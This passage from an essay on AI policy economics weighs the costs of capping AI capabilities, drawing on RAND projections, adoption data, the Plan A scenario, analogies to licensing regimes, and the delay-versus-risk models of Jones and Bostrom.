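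A law that permitted only advisors would have a separate cost. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them entirely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World on average, and 2.6 points higher in the median simulation. RAND puts Agent World's output at about 3.6 times Tool World's by 2045, but a steady 2.6-point gap in growth would make it only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Much of the gap between these two ratios probably comes from a few simulations with explosive growth. RAND calls its results an upper bound because Agent World assumes that developers have made autonomous AI safe. Fear that they won't is the main reason for a cap.

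### What current models could still do

People haven't yet found all the uses of the models they already have. A columnist for Semafor thinks that, with enough data centres, today's capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says that AI frozen at its present level would still transform the economy as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. The claim helps his case for a slowdown, but figures on how companies use AI give it some support.

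In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, little changed from the year before. These figures are self-reported, and a company may use agents for a while before its accounts show any effect.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Writing code was evidently not the only thing limiting software output, since people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users who want it.

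This evidence has two possible explanations. If organisations are slow to change, a cap would cost little for some years, because they would be slow to adopt a better model too. If they hold back because current models make too many mistakes, a cap would cost much more, because a more reliable model would remove that obstacle. The programming result fits the first explanation better but does not rule out the second.

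The design of the cap also matters. The MIRI draft lets its council restrict the production of new chips, which would slow both the spread of existing models and the training of new ones. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving most of a company's compute for customers, which would instead limit training while helping existing models spread.

### Plan A's growth figures

Plan A's supporters say that a cap need not make anyone poorer. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that governments in the scenario cap growth at one doubling a year, and that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

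These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's economic model and are not findings about any real economy. They depend on the assumption that AI systems and robots can take over nearly all work within a few years. Séb Krier, a critic who works for an AI laboratory, thinks the model moves far too quickly from AI performing a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of an organisation. The reviewer, who mostly supports the plan, guesses 30% to 60% a year. Pethokoukis (2026) says in *Superintelligence soon* that the economic argument isn't great even for people who accept the technological one.

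The figures also can't show that other caps would have a low economic cost, because Plan A's growth comes from running enormous numbers of expert-level models, which nobody could train under the MIRI draft.

The scenario's price for robot permits is one measure of what a limit costs. Plan A also caps robots, at 80 million in the United States in 2032, and companies pay about $200,000 for each permit, which is what a buyer would pay to have one more robot than the law allows. If all 80 million robots needed permits at that price, the government would collect $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. The reviewer reports a citizens' dividend of $45,000 that year, while Astral Codex Ten has the dividend start at $25,000 in 2033 and reach $1.6 million by 2035. The dividend would thus come largely from the scarcity that the cap creates, which gives voters a reason to keep the cap after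 its original purpose has gone.

### Price and quality without a better rival

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged business customers $30 for every million word fragments they sent to the model. Fourteen months later, it charged $5 for GPT-4o, a better model. Cheaper computing explains part of the fall, but competition matters too. In May 2024, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its own free. Their costs can't have fallen that much in a few weeks. Some of these companies may have been selling at a loss, which they would not do forever.

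This kind of competition could survive a cap that held many developers to the same limit. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity under Plan A, with many companies selling equivalent products. They would compete for customers on price, speed, privacy and connections to other software. The law would stop them from winning customers with a much more capable model, so the pressure to make models better would weaken.

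Krier thinks that using a ceiling to spread AI is like calling rent control a housing policy. He adds that forcing companies to publish their methods would discourage them from inventing new ones. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends the weaker incentive to find new algorithms as "a feature, not a bug", since nobody can make the world forget an algorithm. It also accepts that the plan would sharply cut AI companies' profits in the short run. The comparison with rent control is only half right, because rent control limits the price a landlord can charge, whereas a capability cap lets companies sell as many copies as they like at any price. Krier's point about disclosure stands, and the only answer to it is that slower invention is worth having.

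Free use of a single public advisor would put pressure on the government's budget, and the easiest way to save money would be to use less computing for each answer. If the advisor answered a billion questions a day at 0.2 cents each, it would cost $730 million a year. Halving the computing would save $365 million, and few users would notice. The runner asking about insulin would get a slightly less careful answer and have nothing better to compare it with. In a market, a rival could advertise the difference. A public system would need independent testers who regularly put the same questions to it and published the results, or several approved suppliers that people could choose between.

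### Licences and newcomers

Licensing has kept newcomers out of other industries. From 1938 until Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the Board never admitted a new major carrier. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, so the Board's rules did not apply to it. In the 1960s it charged roughly half as much per mile between Los Angeles and San Francisco as licensed airlines charged on similar routes in the East.

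The Board's job included protecting the airlines it regulated, but an AI regulator need not protect AI companies. Drug regulation is a fairer comparison because its purpose is safety. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs worked, and the number of new drugs a year fell by more than half over the following decade. The law was probably only part of the cause, since the number also fell in Britain, which did not yet require such proof. The law also kept useless drugs away from patients, a benefit that a count of new drugs doesn't measure.

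For AI, the main barrier would be costs that do not shrink with the size of the company. If auditors, secure buildings and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. Monitoring hardware would matter less. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

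A cap also makes it cheaper to match the largest private models. Under the MIRI limit, the largest lawful training run would cost roughly $2 million, which many universities could afford. The number of newcomers would depend on which effect was stronger. A low limit with simple registration might let in more developers than the market does now, while a high limit with thorough licensing would probably leave only today's large companies.

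Tradable permits could help smaller developers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes them to cut emissions from running AI models, and claims that they would provably reduce computation. A university that found a more efficient method could sell the permits it no longer needed. But rich companies might buy up the permits, so a government that wanted newcomers to be able to compete would have to limit how many each company could hold.

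### How economists weigh delay against risk

The cost of a cap means little until somebody compares it with the danger the cap reduces. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers a simple way to do that. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate g a year but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

v(c) < g / δ.

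Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and society should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the rule.

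How long society would run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, society would run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is above 1, well-being has a maximum that no amount of money can exceed, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction.

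In a second model, people face the whole risk at once, and AI may also improve medicine. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that people in Jones's model would accept in return for 10% annual growth.

| γ | AI has no effect on death rates | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200. This changes the answer so much because longer lives and the risk of extinction are both measured in lives, and a longer life does not lose its value as people get richer. Medical gains are therefore a stronger argument against a cap than economic growth is. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. For the many people who would consider extinction much worse, all these figures are too high.

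In Jones's first model, society chooses only when to stop. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to pauses during which safety improves. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version pausing is the better choice in some cases where it was not in the original.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with Philip Trammell, gives a different reason not to slow down. People spend more on safety as they get richer, so humanity may be passing through a "time of perils" in which it can build dangerous technology but can't yet afford enough protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it adds danger in the meantime. This is a good argument against slowing the whole economy, but a weaker one against a cap on AI, because the same models might supply both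 the growth and the danger, and a cap could hold them back while other industries kept growing.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would live about 1,400 years if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence at once then raises life expectancy if the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies

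(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any p below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

That calculation compares building now with never building. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. In a simplified version, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year, multiplied by the chance that AI succeeds. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, because so many people are young. The table shows the best wait at each rate, starting from a 20% risk.

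| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7.7 years |
| 25% | 3.2 years | 7.0 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

With the lower death rate, the best wait would cover much of Plan A's decade, so Bostrom's conclusion that delays should be short depends partly on how he models ageing.

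Whose interests count matters even more. Bostrom's table counts only people alive now, but extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would prevent all later generations from existing. In a note introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out future generations and that anyone choosing a timeline would need to consider them. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who at 58 has less time to wait than most, still calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

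Bostrom would often move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. On this view, the MIRI draft would use up the delay too early, when researchers can't yet learn from the available models what the dangerous ones will be like.

### One year's delay

Suppose building advanced AI now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and waiting a year reduces this to 9% but leaves output 5% lower in every later year. With Jones's value of 6, losing 5% of consumption is as bad for people as losing 0.83% of the value of being alive. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% increases that value by 1.1%, so the delay is worthwhile. The smallest fall in risk that would justify the delay depends on these assumptions.

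| Assumption | Smallest fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Output stays 5% lower in every later year | 0.75 percentage points |
| Output is 5% lower for one year out of the next 40, then catches up | 0.02 points |
| Output stays 5% lower, and AI would have halved the death rate of 0.8% | 1.1 points |

The prospect of better medicine reverses the answer, because the one-point fall in risk no longer justifies the wait. But whether output catches up matters far more, since it changes the threshold for justifying the delay about fortyfold. Output would stay lower if every later stage of growth also came a year late. It would catch up if growth eventually hit a limit, such as the energy supply, that the economy would reach with or without the delay.

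Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year, but whether that would reduce the risk by 0.02 points or 2 depends on what researchers do with the time.

The timing of the delay also matters. With γ = 2, v rises to 69 once people are ten times as rich as today, and a permanent 5% loss of output is then worth accepting to reduce risk by only about 0.07 percentage points. If AI makes people that much richer before it becomes dangerous, a limit that rises early and holds later, as Plan A's does, would cost them much less than one that holds from the start.
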